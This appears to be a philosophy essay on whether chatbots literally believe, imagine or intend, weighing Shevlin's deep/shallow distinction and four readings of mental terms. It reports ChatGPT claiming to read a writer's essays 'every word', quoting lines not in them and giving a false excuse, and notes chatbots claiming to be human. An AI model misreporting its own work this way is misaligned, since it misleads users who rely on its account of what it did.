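The argument against the claim that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" is more convincing. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Likewise, a system that predicts tokens might also have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* calls views that ascribe any mentality to language models "inflationist", and notes that most writers defend or attack one mental capacity at a time. That seems wiser than judging them all together, because the evidence for belief is much better than the evidence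 for, say, desire.

### Avowals, reasons, blame and sympathy

According to the argument from human discourse, people use mental words to avow their states of mind, give reasons, hold one another responsible and respond with sympathy. Chatbots now take part in some of this.

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić examine the conversation in detail. ChatGPT hadn't retrieved the essays, but when she asked how it would know which were the strongest, it replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". It called one piece "stunning", a word people normally use to give their own judgement of something they have read. When Guinzburg grew suspicious, it wrote "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines that weren't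 in her essay.

These sentences have the form of avowals. When a person says that she is reading something, we normally believe her without asking for evidence, but ChatGPT's statements here gave us no reason to believe them.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) gives a general reason to distrust such reports. People constantly write about their thoughts and feelings, so a system trained on their writing will produce similar reports even if it has no thoughts or feelings. Similarly, a cue card explains why a television presenter says "I'm delighted to be here", whether or not he is delighted. Shevlin distinguishes this from the "just autocomplete" argument, which he rejects because a system may be correctly described both as predicting tokens and as believing something. But if training alone explains a report of sadness, we don't need to suppose that the system is sad in order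 to explain the report.

His other reason is that chatbots make plainly false claims about themselves, including that they are human. Both are good reasons to doubt models' reports about themselves, but we can't learn from them how often the reports are wrong. To find that out, researchers could change something inside a model and see whether its reports change to match.

Avowals of belief are easier to check than avowals of feeling. If a chatbot writes that it thinks the shop is shut, we can see whether it then recommends a different shop. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models' stated probabilities were good guides to their decisions, which is some evidence that these reports are informative. The difference also fits Bennett and Hacker's account of avowals, in which "it hurts" replaces crying and "I think that" is added to speech, since a chatbot produces plenty of speech but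 has never cried.

Chatbots give reasons as readily as they avow things. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it hadn't mentioned certain details because the website Substack had prevented it from fetching her essay. The explanation was relevant and coherent, but it falsely implied that ChatGPT had read her articles on another site. People also sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. The important question is whether a stated reason influences later conduct. Suppose an agent keeps rerunning a program and says it is doing so because the output file is empty. If it stops when we put the right data in the file, the reason was probably real.

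Chatbots fall furthest short on responsibility. ChatGPT told Guinzburg, "I owe you a full, honest response here", but if she had closed the window, it is hard to see what would have owed her anything. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and judge them appropriately, from moral agency, which includes responsibility for one's actions. They regard it as contested whether language models have even moral competence. They suggest calling a system that pursues goals with some independence an "agentic tool", since people still set its objectives and the conditions in which it works.

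Users do ask chatbots every day to get it right next time, though, and it often helps. Shanahan observed that nobody asks this of a watch. He also mentions that models do better on reasoning problems when told to think step by step. Such instructions resemble the way we correct a colleague, although they aren't blame.

Chatbots attract a great deal of sympathy. In *Behaviourism's Revenge*, Shevlin (2025) describes how users of the AI companion app Replika reacted when it abruptly removed erotic role-play. They said that their companions had been "lobotomized" and mourned them like partners. Shevlin distinguishes *ironic* attributions of mental states, which people make playfully, as when a reader falls for Mr Darcy, from *unironic* ones, which they would stand by on reflection. Many users are probably somewhere in between, but in a 2025 survey covering about seventy countries, roughly a third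 of participants said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be conscious.

So the third premise, as it stands, is false of chatbots. A supporter of the argument could amend it to say that the role of mental words requires *sincere* avowals and *deserved* sympathy, but the amended premise can't be used to show that a chatbot has no beliefs. To avow a belief sincerely is to say what one believes, so we would have to know whether the chatbot believes anything before we could tell whether its avowals were sincere.

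### Believing

Shevlin calls a mental concept *deep* if whether it applies depends on how a system works inside, and *shallow* if that depends mainly on what the system does. Similarly, we say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. He argues that "believes" is comparatively shallow, since we ascribe beliefs largely from stable patterns of behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against factory farms, for example, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong.

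If the chatbot believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, we should expect more from it than that one sentence. We should expect it to tell a driver in Kigali to go south to reach Burundi, and to object if she proposes to go north. Its ability to complete "Twinkle, twinkle" gives us no comparable expectations about what else it will say.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating what chatbots say as role-play. A strong version of this idea is a form of the metaphor view, on which "the chatbot thinks it's Burundi" is like "Hamlet thinks his uncle is a murderer". Shevlin objects that a character behaves intelligibly because a real author or actor has beliefs and intentions, so the comparison needs somebody behind the role. Early models, which drifted from one voice to another, could perhaps play roles without an actor. He likens them to a parlour game in which each player adds to a story after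 seeing only a fragment of it. Current systems keep a steady character, take in new information, search the web and work with other systems. This doesn't prove that there is an actor, because training could produce a steady character on its own. But it is hard to explain how a system uses what it has just found out without supposing that it stores the information and acts on it, which is much of what people mean by "believes".

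Some theories of belief set further conditions. On one that Shevlin mentions, human beliefs grow stronger when left alone, and evidence against them feels unpleasant. Chatbots probably don't meet these conditions. This matters only if "believes" is restricted to whatever produces belief in humans. "Sees" isn't restricted in that way, as Figdor's example of the mantis shrimp shows. People also said that dogs believe things long before anyone had a theory of how human beliefs change over time.

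A chatbot often loses what it picks up during a conversation when the conversation ends, but a belief can be brief. A man with severe amnesia can believe that it is raining while he looks out of the window. The best conclusion is that "believes" can be literal when applied to a chat system or an agent, and that some statements about what these systems believe may well be true in the ordinary sense. The evidence has to come from how the system's answers and actions fit together, since "I believe" shows very little on its own. The word applies much less clearly to the bare function that gives probabilities, because the function does nothing until someone runs it.

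### Imagining

Mental imagery is one of Shevlin's deep concepts. When people with aphantasia solve puzzles about rotated objects, we say that they do it without mental images, not that they have an unusual kind of mental image. So when a chatbot solves such a puzzle, or writes "I'm picturing a purple square", that gives us no reason to think it pictures anything, and the remark is at best figurative.

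A user can ask a chatbot to imagine that a shop is shut. The chatbot can plan an afternoon on that assumption, then drop it when the user asks for the shop's real opening hours. If it reliably keeps the assumption separate from the facts, "it is imagining that the shop is shut" can be literally true in the sense of supposing.

To tell whether a system runs simulations, we need to know what happens inside it. The Othello model kept track of the board, but that isn't the same as trying out a move before making it. The warehouse robot tests its route in advance, so it has a better claim to imagine what will happen.

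### Intending, and an agent in a blue blazer

In 2025, the company Anthropic put a version of its chatbot Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small vending business. Shevlin writes in his 2026 paper that Claudius "expressed an intention to deliver goods to customers itself", wearing a blazer and tie. This is easy to accept because Shevlin says only that Claudius "expressed" an intention. If Stone and Stojnić are right about meaning, Claudius's sentence has its ordinary meaning, and an English sentence of that kind expresses an intention even when an actor speaks it. It is harder to accept that Claudius *intended* to deliver the goods, a claim that means something different on each of the four readings.

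- On the nonsense view, it says nothing true or false, and neither does its denial.
- On the metaphor view, it is literally false, but it may convey something true, for instance that Claudius produced the kind of text that a person with this plan would write.
- On the technical view, it is literal, and whether it is true depends on the definition. If "intends" means "has generated a plan", it is true. If the plan must also steer what the system does next, it is probably false.
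- According to literalism, it says of Claudius what we would say of a shopkeeper who intended to make the delivery. It can be true only if Claudius was set on doing so.

The literalist should probably deny that Claudius intended to make a delivery. As Shevlin describes such cases, what the system says about itself has no connection with anything that controls its behaviour. A shopkeeper who intends to deliver a parcel, by contrast, will get up and try the door, even if someone has locked him in without his knowledge. Claudius's lack of a body is not the whole reason, since the shopkeeper has an intention he cannot carry out, and Baker's amnesiac still had intentions while being badly wrong about who he was.

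An agent's other plans can control what it does. Suppose Claudius had written in its notes that it would raise the price of a drink the next day, then read them in the morning and raised the price. We would then have as much reason to call "Claudius intended to raise the price" literally true as the engineers' report that their robot intends to go by aisle 9. In both cases a stored plan controls what the machine does, though this wouldn't show that Claudius wanted the money.
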